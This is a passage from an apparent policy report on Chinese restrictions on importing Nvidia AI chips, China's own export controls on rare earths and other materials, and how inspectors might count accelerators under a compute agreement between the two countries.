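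In September the Cyberspace Administration went further and told companies including ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the internet group Alibaba to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. The RTX Pro 6000D was another product Nvidia made to comply with US export controls. Several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands and had begun tests with Nvidia's server suppliers. The Financial Times reported all of this, citing three unnamed people.

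The newspaper first reported that the regulator had told companies to stop buying "all" Nvidia AI chips. It later removed the word "all", and Bloomberg Government issued *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) as a correction for that reason. Claims that China banned Nvidia's chips outright in September 2025 therefore go beyond the evidence. Informal guidance commonly causes such confusion because, without a published text, outsiders can't tell exactly what an order covers or when officials have relaxed it. A company that thinks the order is wrong also has nothing to appeal against.

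The cancelled orders may not have cost Nvidia much. Reuters reported that large Chinese technology companies initially showed little interest in the RTX Pro 6000D, and that some declined to order it. They thought it was expensive for what it could do and hoped the US government would soon allow sales of a better chip.

Guidance works only on companies that officials contact and that are inclined to obey, whereas customs officers can stop the chips at the port. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that China had sent officers to major ports to inspect chip shipments, and Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports* adds that the Cyberspace Administration was reportedly coordinating the work. The inspectors first looked for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, both of which American law allowed Nvidia to sell. They later extended the checks to all advanced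 semiconductors to catch smuggled ones, according to one person quoted in the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. Chinese customs had previously done little to stop chips as long as the importer paid the duty, although smugglers had reportedly brought in at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's best chips in three months.

If that person was right, Chinese customs officers were looking for goods that US law forbids sending to China. Chinese customs did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports*, which carries Reuters' summary.

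### Data centres and public buyers

The rule for state-funded data centres may be the broadest of the measures and is one of the least certain. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report of 5 November 2025, describes guidance that new data-centre projects with any state money may use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

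Two unnamed people told Reuters about the guidance. They did not identify the body that issued it, and they did not know whether it applied across China or only in some provinces. The Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, did not respond to questions. One of the people gave the example of a private company's project in a north-western province that had planned to use Nvidia chips and was now on hold.

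If the guidance is national and officials apply it literally, it covers many projects. Reuters found in government tenders that AI data-centre projects had received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and most data centres in China have received some state funding. But the guidance applies to new projects, so American chips in finished data centres could stay, and their share would fall only as China built more data centres.

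Procurement lists are a gentler measure than bans. They steer public buyers toward listed chips, which reduces sales of unlisted ones. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List* cites the Financial Times as saying that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had added domestic AI chips to the government's procurement list for the first time, shortly before President Trump cleared the H200 for China on 8 December 2025. The list, known as Xinchuang, goes to ministries, state-owned companies and public institutions. It includes no foreign AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*.

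In May 2026 China's official technology security bodies certified nine domestic AI chips as "secure and reliable" for state procurement, in a new category for training and inference chips (inference means running a finished model). Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* lists two from Huawei's Ascend series, two from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, and one each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. Cambricon was on the December list but not this one. Companies submit products for testing voluntarily, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips*, so Cambricon's absence doesn't mean its chips failed.

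Both lists are aimed at public buyers. A private company such as ByteDance can ignore them when it pays for its own data centre, so Beijing needed another way to control purchases of the H200.

### Import approval for the H200 in 2026

Washington had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the sellers had asked to export, according to Mathur in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

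That month the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of what Washington had approved and about 6 per cent of what the sellers had requested.

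ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each company's American licences covered up to about 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to James. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says they had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, awaiting permission to enter the mainland (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). One person said that several major internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months. Three people said that small quantities had also entered through intermediaries and indirect routes. Beijing had yet to approve large-scale imports.

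The stockpile equals more than half of the 1.12 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI attributes to China. If the stored chips draw as much power as H100s do in a working data centre, running them all would take about 720 megawatts.

Keeping US accelerators out is also expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October 2026, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That was three times the price a year earlier. American controls originally made these chips scarce, but they no longer explain why a buyer with an American licence must pay this much while 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong.

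Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, confirmed on 17 November that the shipments had since stopped. She also said that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1 per cent in the previous quarter, when China first allowed sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Nvidia has not said how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200.

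The $2.4 billion in revenue seems too low for a stockpile of 600,000 H200s. If few H200s had reached Hong Kong by mid-July, as Kessler testified, nearly all of the stockpile must have arrived within four months. But the revenue would come to only $4,000 a chip, and Nvidia charges about $11,400 for a much weaker graphics card. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 H200s, the number eight companies would have received at 10,000 each. The revenue therefore fits the number of chips that Beijing let in much better than the number in storage. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stored chips as sold, or the figure of 600,000 may be too high.

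Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Having a warehouse full of chips that customers can't import would be a sufficient reason to stop. The US government may also have become less comfortable with the trade, since Congress was preparing new restrictions. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, on the "national security dynamics" that were changing the company's market, which could refer to either government's actions. It is also unclear what will happen to the chips already in Hong Kong.

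Chinese companies have meanwhile tried to buy weaker chips. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The card is designed for professional workstations, but the companies want it mainly for inference. They will not get nearly that many soon. Nvidia told partners that they might receive 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for, according to one person cited in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. For these three buyers, that would be roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Commercial deliveries will start in early 2027.

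It is unclear whether China will allow imports of the cards. In September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration told some of the same companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, which performs about as well.

### Why Beijing limits the purchases

In public, Chinese officials blame American controls. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 17 November 2026 that the United States was practising "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Six days later, according to Global Times, a reporter asked him whether China was negotiating to buy less advanced American chips, and he replied that China had already made its position clear. An Nvidia spokesperson, by contrast, complained on the record in October about "China's own limit on US imports". The Chinese government rarely explains those limits, so its motives have to be inferred from what it lets in and keeps out.

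Fear of backdoors explains the rules on government work well. The Ministry of State Security's warning was about confidential posts, the H20 notices were strongest for official and security-related uses, and the list of May 2026 is explicitly a security certification. This fear explains the treatment of private companies less well. If officials believed that Nvidia's chips let Americans observe or disable a data centre, they would be unlikely to reserve the chips for training, where an intruder could steal or ruin the country's best models. Limiting the number of chips offers some protection against a kill switch, because fewer would stop working at once, but it does little to prevent spying.

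Some buyers with military connections also seem unworried, though they have the most reason to fear an American backdoor. In July 2026 The Wire China compared Nvidia's list of Chinese partners with procurement records. It found that at least 23 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply institutions that the United States has blacklisted for ties to the Chinese military. The customers included a unit of the People's Liberation Army. Some tenders named Nvidia chips or required chips that matched their specifications. The records don't show that every deal included Nvidia products or that the suppliers delivered them, and some of the bids came before the warnings of 2025. The average contract was worth only about $250,000. A laboratory can also reduce the risk from a backdoor by keeping a machine off the internet.

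More of the record is consistent with China protecting its domestic chipmakers. The September 2025 order came after Chinese regulators had concluded that domestic processors performed about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Diena.lt's *Kinija imasi veiksmų prieš JAV technologijų gigantę*, a Lithuanian report based on the Financial Times. Officials also expected domestic production to grow enough to meet demand. The data-centre rule and the procurement lists give Huawei and its competitors customers who might otherwise have chosen Nvidia, partly because their developers are used to Nvidia's software. China is also open about the policy. In January 2026 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the senior body of the Communist Party, that China must use "extraordinary measures" to develop core technologies.

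The weakness of this explanation is that blocking an H200 sale helps Huawei only if Huawei has a chip to sell instead. US controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make. Once domestic chips run out, keeping Nvidia's chips in storage leaves China with less compute without protecting Chinese chipmakers.

Beijing could address that problem by rationing American chips, letting them in for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and keeping the inference market for domestic suppliers. The Information described this policy in July, and it would explain why the leading AI developers get H200s while state-funded projects have to buy Chinese chips.

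But the amounts are smaller than the policy implies. Even if ten companies had each received 10,000 H200s, the total would be only half the reported ceiling of 200,000. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would take about ten months to complete a 10^26-operation training run, which is slow for a company trying to keep up with American competitors. If Beijing's aim were only to supply chips for training, it could have released another 100,000 from Hong Kong without exceeding its own limit. The RTX Pro 5500 orders are also inconsistent with a training-only policy, since the companies want those cards for inference. They may be betting that officials will relent once domestic chips run short.

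The evidence that Beijing is bargaining is mostly about timing. The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases* notes that the order against the RTX Pro 6000D came just after China accused Nvidia of breaking competition law when it bought the networking company Mellanox. Officials can reverse unpublished guidance overnight, and 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could enter the mainland quickly if Washington offered something in return. Beijing has also avoided looking eager. In 2025 its commerce ministry denied that the United States had allowed H20 sales at China's request. But negotiators usually want something specific, and China has not publicly tied any demand to these chips. Procurement lists and domestic-only data centres are also hard to bargain with because they take years to build up and can't be traded away quickly.

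One arm of the Chinese state is reportedly helping companies get the chips that others keep out, and this is the hardest evidence to reconcile with any single motive. Foreign intelligence and security officials told the New York Times that the Ministry of State Security has run a campaign for at least two years to help companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into China. *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* reports that the team in charge answers directly to the minister, Chen Yixin. The officials are unnamed and work for governments with an interest in the story, but Chen's own published writing partly supports their account. In April 2026 he told readers of a party journal to "deepen the struggle against blockades" and to solve the problem of technologies that China cannot obtain "by asking, buying or pleading". That language suggests that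 overcoming export controls is a priority, but it doesn't mention smuggling.

This is the ministry that had warned in July 2025 about backdoors in foreign chips.

Chinese state money may also have been involved. The New York Times reported that about $3.6 billion of Chinese government funding passed through companies linked to the family or business associates of Alice Huang, founder of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of smuggling. According to The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026), the money paid for technology projects, including data centres that received Nvidia chips. The research did not establish that the Chinese military had used them. China calls the American espionage allegations against Huang "pure fabrication". If the account of the money is right, the rule for state-funded data centres has exceptions or came too late to cover some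 of the projects.

Beijing has restricted the American chips that Washington was willing to sell, which were slower versions or an older generation, while parts of the Chinese state have reportedly sought the better ones that Washington withheld. Slower American chips compete with Huawei's products, but Blackwell chips do things that Huawei's can't, and by late October 2026 a server full of them cost more than 20 million yuan in China. No single motive explains this pattern, but a government that wanted both a domestic chip industry and as much compute as possible would behave in roughly this way. The main exception is the port checks of October 2025, which were also meant to catch smuggled chips. Alternatively, one ministry may not have known about or approved of what another was doing.

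Protection and rationing together therefore seem to best explain the limits on private companies, while fear of backdoors seems to best explain the rules on sensitive government work. Beijing's treatment of the RTX Pro 5500 will test the first explanation. The card is meant for inference, where Chinese chips are supposed to take over, so if protection is the priority, officials will block most deliveries in 2027. If the cards enter freely, the shortage of compute has become more urgent than protecting Huawei's market.

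### What this does to safeguards in American chips

A reporting function in US accelerators gives no information about Huawei's chips, so each purchase of US accelerators that Beijing blocks reduces the share of China's compute that the function covers. But that share matters less than the number of chips the function misses.

If China had a million accelerators equal to the H100, and 900,000 of them were American chips with a perfect reporting function, the government could still break a limit on training by using the other 100,000. Those chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. The uncovered share will be much larger than 10 per cent, because Chinese chips are taking over whole data centres.

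The H200s in Hong Kong would not help much with verification even if Beijing released them all. Fleet Intelligence supports them only without attestation, so an inspector could collect readings from them but would have less reason to trust those readings.

A visible tracking function may also reduce the number of chips that China buys. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over a proposal for such a function, and the notices against the H20 came to light within two weeks. If the Chip Security Act becomes law, the regulator will be able to cite an actual requirement, and Chinese officials who want to keep Nvidia out for commercial reasons will have a security argument that is hard to refute.

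The number of sales lost to the tracking function would depend on why Beijing discourages purchases. If it fears backdoors, an American chip without tracking would sell much better in China than one with it. If it wants to protect Chinese chipmakers, it would block most American chips with or without tracking. For commercial buyers, the evidence better fits protectionism. Leaving out tracking also would not remove the suspicion of backdoors, because Beijing suspected the H20 despite Nvidia's denial that it contained anything of the sort.

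Beijing has been more willing to accept hardware it distrusts when that hardware performs well. It let in some H200s for training even though American rules require a laboratory in the United States to test the chips first. It might accept a Blackwell chip with a reporting function for similar reasons, at least for a few private companies. But in early December 2026 Congress was preparing to ban the sale of Blackwell chips to China, which leaves Washington trying to attach conditions to chips that Beijing is already turning away.

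China's import approvals could still help an inspector. Chinese officials approve H200s case by case, so they need to know how many each company is getting. The United States has corresponding records of the chips it licensed and those that passed through its customs on the way to China. If both governments kept serial numbers and agreed to compare them, they could account for the legally traded H200s without adding anything to the chips. The comparison would miss smuggled accelerators and all Ascend chips, and China would have to share records about restrictions it has mostly never published.

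## How China's own export controls work

China's export controls rest on published laws and on notices from the Ministry of Commerce, whereas Chinese officials limit imports of American chips mostly through unpublished guidance. Since 2023 the ministry has applied export controls to materials that chipmakers need. In October 2025 it announced that the controls would also cover some goods that foreign companies make outside China.

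### Licences, end users and lists

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). The law covers military goods, nuclear goods and "dual-use items", which are goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the procedure for dual-use items in its *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024).

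An exporter needs a licence for anything on the ministry's control list and for anything under a temporary control, which lasts up to two years at a time. It also needs one for unlisted goods if it knows, or should know, that they could endanger China's security or contribute to terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The law counts technical data as a controlled item, and it treats giving a controlled item to a foreigner as an export if the giver is Chinese. A Chinese engineer could therefore break the law by sharing a design file with a foreigner inside China.

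A single-item licence allows one shipment to one end user within a year. Exporters with a good compliance system and steady customers can get a general licence, which allows repeated shipments for up to three years. The ministry has 45 working days to decide on an application, but the time it spends consulting experts or visiting the end user doesn't count toward the limit.

An exporter applying for a licence must submit documents certifying who will use the goods and for what. The ministry can ask for the end user's government to issue or certify these documents. The end user must promise not to change the use or pass the goods on without the ministry's permission, and the exporter must later report the goods' arrival, installation and use. If an end user doesn't cooperate with a check, the ministry can put it on a watchlist, which makes licences harder to get. For worse offences, or if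 the ministry considers a buyer a threat to national security, it can blacklist the buyer and ban sales of controlled goods to it. The ministry published its first blacklist under the regulation in January 2025, naming the defence company General Dynamics and 27 other American entities (Caixin Global, 2025).

Article 48 of the law allows China to take countermeasures against a country that endangers China's security or interests by "abusing export control measures". The article does not define abuse or limit the countermeasures.

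A separate catalogue under China's foreign trade law lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 entries, 23 of them in AI, including some on chip design and computing clusters (Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026). Exporters must already register exports of these technologies, but the ministries have not decided which activities this covers.

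### Gallium, germanium and antimony

China introduced export restrictions on these three metals in stages between August 2023 and September 2024. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington added high-bandwidth memory to its own controls, China's Ministry of Commerce (2024) announced that it would in principle refuse to license exports of the metals, or of superhard materials, to the United States. The notice, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated, also tightened checks on graphite and prohibited all dual-use exports to American military users. Anyone, in any country, who passed the restricted Chinese materials on to an American buyer would be legally responsible.

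That threat did not stop all shipments. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused shortages in the United States and that some companies got supplies through third countries.

China's control over the three metals varies. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). American buyers therefore have far more alternative sources of antimony. A gallium ban would do less direct harm to accelerators, which are mostly silicon, than to the radio and power chips that use gallium compounds.

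### Rare earths and goods made abroad

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Small amounts of some help the strong magnets in motors keep their magnetism when hot. In April 2025, after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. The requirement was still in force on 1 December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

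On 9 October 2025 the ministry announced much broader controls. Some covered five more rare earths, processing equipment and battery materials. The most unusual was *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which requires foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before they send certain goods from one foreign country to another. It applies to

- listed goods made abroad, if Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1 per cent of their value
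- listed goods and metals made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets
- listed goods and metals that originally came from China.

The listed goods are certain magnets, components that contain them, and sputtering targets, pieces of material that chip factories use to coat wafers with thin films. Accelerators are not on the list, but the tools and materials for making them may be.

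According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, this was the first time China extended its export controls to foreign-made products. Geopolitechs traces the notice's legal basis to Article 49 of the 2024 regulation. It also reports that people called the notice China's version of the foreign direct product rule, which the United States has used against Huawei. An anonymous source said the lithography company ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments.

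### One shipment under the October rules

To illustrate how the October notice would work, suppose a German company buys Chinese dysprosium, puts it into magnets, and builds the magnets into a motor for a Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines. The motor sells for €10,000 and contains €30 worth of the dysprosium.

1. The Chinese supplier sends the dysprosium with a Declaration of Compliance, a form which warns the buyer that Chinese controls apply to the metal and to some products made from it.
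2. The German company works out the Chinese share of the motor's value. It is 0.3 per cent, three times the threshold, so the motor needs a licence.
3. The German company applies to the ministry in Beijing, either directly or through an agent. If the documents exist in several languages, the Chinese version is definitive.
4. It submits the sales contract, a technical description or test report, and proof of who will use the motor and for what. The ministry can ask for more. A Korean customs broker quoted in Asia Economy's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* expected officials to examine the bill of materials, which records each supplier and price.
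5. The ministry decides. It would in principle refuse a foreign military user, a company on its watchlist or blacklist, or a subsidiary in which such a company holds at least half the shares.
6. If the ministry approves, the German company ships the motor with its own Declaration of Compliance, and the Dutch company has to check whether its own exports need licences.

Whether the Dutch company needed a Chinese licence would depend on what it sold. It would need one to ship the motor to a Taiwanese chip factory as a spare part. If it built the motor into a machine worth €100 million, it would need one only if the machine contained at least €100,000 worth of controlled Chinese rare earths. The rule is therefore stricter on cheap components than on the expensive machines they go into.

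Because the motor is for chipmaking equipment, the ministry would look closely at which chips the equipment makes. The notice requires case-by-case review for items used to develop or produce logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials for making either. The 14-nanometre limit covers the processors of all current leading accelerators. Research on AI "with potential military uses" also gets case-by-case review, although under the same notice the ministry will in principle refuse anything that could improve military capabilities. A large language model could fall under either provision, so officials would have a lot of discretion.

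No foreign company has had to go through this procedure for goods it made itself. The part of the notice covering such goods was due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but the ministry suspended it on 7 November. Only the part on goods that originally came from China took effect, and it was in force for about four weeks. How strictly Beijing would have judged chip-related applications is unknown.

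### The suspensions and the threat of November 2026

The suspensions were part of a trade truce that President Trump and President Xi agreed to in late October 2025. In November 2026, China extended the suspensions for about two months.

| Chinese measure | Announced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, with stricter checks on graphite | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
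| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and for related equipment | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Licences for foreign-made goods with Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

On 9 November 2026, the day before the October 2025 suspensions would have ended, the ministry extended them to 10 January 2027 and gave no other details (The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The truce runs to the same date.

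The suspension of China's export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November. On 17 November the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with its new rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. Beijing could have carried out that threat by simply letting the ban return, but on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January.

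Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, as saying China was "having some patience" with Washington but had "many options". The extension came the day after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, who favours selling chips to China, as chief executive. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before that but might have announced it a few days early to send Trump a message.

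On 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. The ministry replied the next day that it "reserves the right to take necessary measures", according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It did not announce a countermeasure in that reply either.

A suspension also doesn't guarantee supplies. American buyers of the three metals still need ordinary Chinese licences, so Beijing can slow shipments without announcing anything. On 6 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that China had not fully kept its promises on rare earths. UDN's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月 鎵、鍺、銻及石墨等兩用物項至明年1月27日* (2026) cites a think tank's finding that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States had fallen by 75 per cent in the year after the truce. UDN names neither the think tank nor its method, so the figure needs confirmation.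 Because China decides licences one by one, an outsider would struggle to tell a deliberate slowdown from slow paperwork.

### Lawful defence or coercion

The ministry presented the October 2025 controls as lawful, limited in scope and compatible with civilian trade. It also gave a security reason, saying that some foreign organisations had passed on Chinese rare earths that were then put to military use, according to Squire Patton Boggs. American officials called the controls coercion. Trump described China's actions on rare earths as a "moral disgrace" and threatened tariffs and software controls in return.

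Beijing makes the same charge against Washington. In November 2026, the foreign ministry accused it of "economic coercion" when asked about the rule on chip rentals (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). Under that rule, Washington claims authority over advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies large amounts of compute (Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026)).

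China's measures have a basis in its law, and the ban on sales to American military users fits the security explanation well, since Beijing kept it in force throughout the truce. The explanation fits the suspended measures much less well, because if selling gallium to American companies endangered China, a deal on tariffs would not make it safe. The same objection applies to Washington, which restricted the H20 on security grounds and then allowed its sale for a fee. Both governments have real security concerns, but both have traded away controls they justified by those concerns.

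### What the controls mean for checks on chips

If inspectors found that the United States had broken an agreement on AI chips, China could use its export controls to respond without leaving the agreement. Chinese controls helped push Washington to back down in the trade war of 2025. China could also adjust them to fit the breach, delaying licences after a minor one and bringing back the gallium ban after a serious one.

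China already uses these controls in other disputes, so if it stopped gallium exports in February 2027, Washington might not know whether the reason was a hidden data centre, a tariff or the rental rule. An agreement could reduce this uncertainty by stating which controls would return after which breach, and by requiring China to cite an inspection finding when it used them. The penalty would also weaken as American buyers found other suppliers.

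Licence applications could give Beijing information as well. If the October notice took effect, the ministry would learn which foreign companies make parts for chipmaking machines, who buys the parts and what they cost. Over several years, this could indicate which factories were expanding. It would not show how many accelerators a factory had produced or how many were in American data centres. Foreign companies would have good reason to fear that the ministry would share their specifications with Chinese competitors.

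The Declaration of Compliance may be more useful as a model. It passes from seller to buyer with the goods, so each new owner can see which rules apply. A similar document could accompany every accelerator covered by an agreement. It should work better for accelerators than for rare earths, because a serial number can tie the document to a particular chip, whereas nobody can tell where the dysprosium in a finished magnet came from by looking at it. In either case, a smuggler could still throw the document away.

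Article 38 of the 2024 regulation forbids Chinese companies and citizens from accepting a foreign government's visit or inspection related to export controls without the ministry's consent. A company that does so can be fined up to 3 million yuan (about $440,000) and, in the worst cases, ordered to suspend operations. Since December 2024, therefore, even a licensed Chinese buyer of American chips has needed Beijing's permission to let US officials visit or inspect.

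The regulation also offers a way around this. The ministry can certify Chinese importers to foreign governments and inspect them to see whether they keep their promises. In the case of the H200, the ministry could have confirmed whether a buyer with an empty office was a real company. The United States would still be relying on the Chinese government's word, but the ministry could let American officials accompany its inspectors. Under Article 38, the ministry's consent would be enough for a visit related to export controls.

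Goods in third countries would be harder to deal with because the United States and China both now claim authority over them. A Dutch machine with American software and Chinese magnets could need permission from both governments before it went to a factory in Taiwan. For ordinary trade, the company can apply to both and wait. Under a chip agreement, one government might order the company to disclose a customer's name while the other threatened to punish it for complying. The two governments would therefore have to agree whose rules take priority before they asked companies for records.

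## Counting the accelerators on each side

The two governments would need company records mainly to count the accelerators each side has on the day an agreement starts. If this baseline omitted a chip, inspectors who tracked only new chips would never find it.

To establish a baseline, each state would first declare its accelerators by model, serial number and location. Scher and Thiergart would then have international inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. They think governments could start immediately, since this requires access rather than new technology. Checking whether a list is complete is harder, and inspectors would have to combine several kinds of evidence to do it.

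| Evidence | What the inspector learns | What the inspector can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Production records | How many chips the factories made | Factories outside the agreement; working chips written off as scrap |
| Sales records | Who first bought each chip | Resale and smuggling after the first sale |
| Declaration | Model, serial number and location of each listed chip | Anything the state leaves out |
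| Site visits | Whether the listed chips are there | Sites nobody has listed; chips that move between visits |
| Satellite images | The size of a building and its cooling equipment | Small sites; the type of chip inside |
| Power use | Whether a site has the steady demand of a data centre | Small sites; sites that generate their own power |

Site visits are good at exposing false entries in a company's declaration. If a company declares 10,000 accelerators at one site but 5 per cent of them are somewhere else, an inspector who asks to see 100 chips, picked at random by serial number, has only a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95^100) of finding them all. But sampling at declared sites cannot find a chip in an undeclared building. To check for such chips, the inspector has to compare the company's declaration with what factories made and sold.

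### Records for American-designed chips

TSMC and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory hold most of the production records for American-designed accelerators. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one device. Koopmanschap and Barten note that no other company can yet match its scale.

An inspector can check one company's records against another's. Nvidia's Blackwell chip contains two processor dies (single pieces of silicon) and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If Nvidia declares a million of these chips, TSMC should have a record of about two million good dies, and the memory makers should have records of about eight million stacks. If the memory makers had delivered 8.4 million, the extra 400,000 stacks would be enough for 50,000 undeclared chips. But the extra stacks might instead be in storage, or TSMC might have damaged them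 in packaging. Falsely reporting 1 per cent of both dies and memory as scrap could hide 10,000 chips, so inspectors would need to see the scrap as well as the accounts.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Researchers without access to these companies' accounts have much less information. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists its sales evidence as earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and news stories. To estimate who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, then makes small adjustments based on what each customer spent on equipment.

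Epoch AI used these methods to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI placed far fewer chips in particular facilities, about 3 million or 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large facilities.

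These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents, because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents. The conversion divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Nvidia's H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 by this measure, though ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference (running finished models). An agreement that limited inference rather than training would therefore need a different unit.

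The total is also out of date, because Epoch AI's ownership data stopped at the end of 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU accelerators, nearly twice the stock attributed to China. Epoch AI updated its sales database on 24 November 2026, but its summary of the update gives no new world total.

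### Estimating Chinese production

Outsiders have no accounts to examine for Chinese factories, so they estimate output from what goes in. The basic formula is:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Huawei's current Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and a standard wafer has room for roughly 140 such dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, will have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, a figure the research firm calls conservative. If Huawei got 20,000 of those wafers a month and the yield, or share of dies that work, were 30 per cent, it would have enough dies for 5 million chips a year. At a yield of 60 per cent, it would have enough for 10 million.

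Huawei will make nowhere near that many, because it can't get enough memory. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated the company's output for the year at 1.5 million Ascend chips, by adding up the memory available for each model:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, which uses slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity
- 430,000 of the older 910C, with stockpiled and smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory
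- 240,000 of the 950DT with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Changxin Memory Technologies
- 80,000 of the 950DT with smuggled memory.

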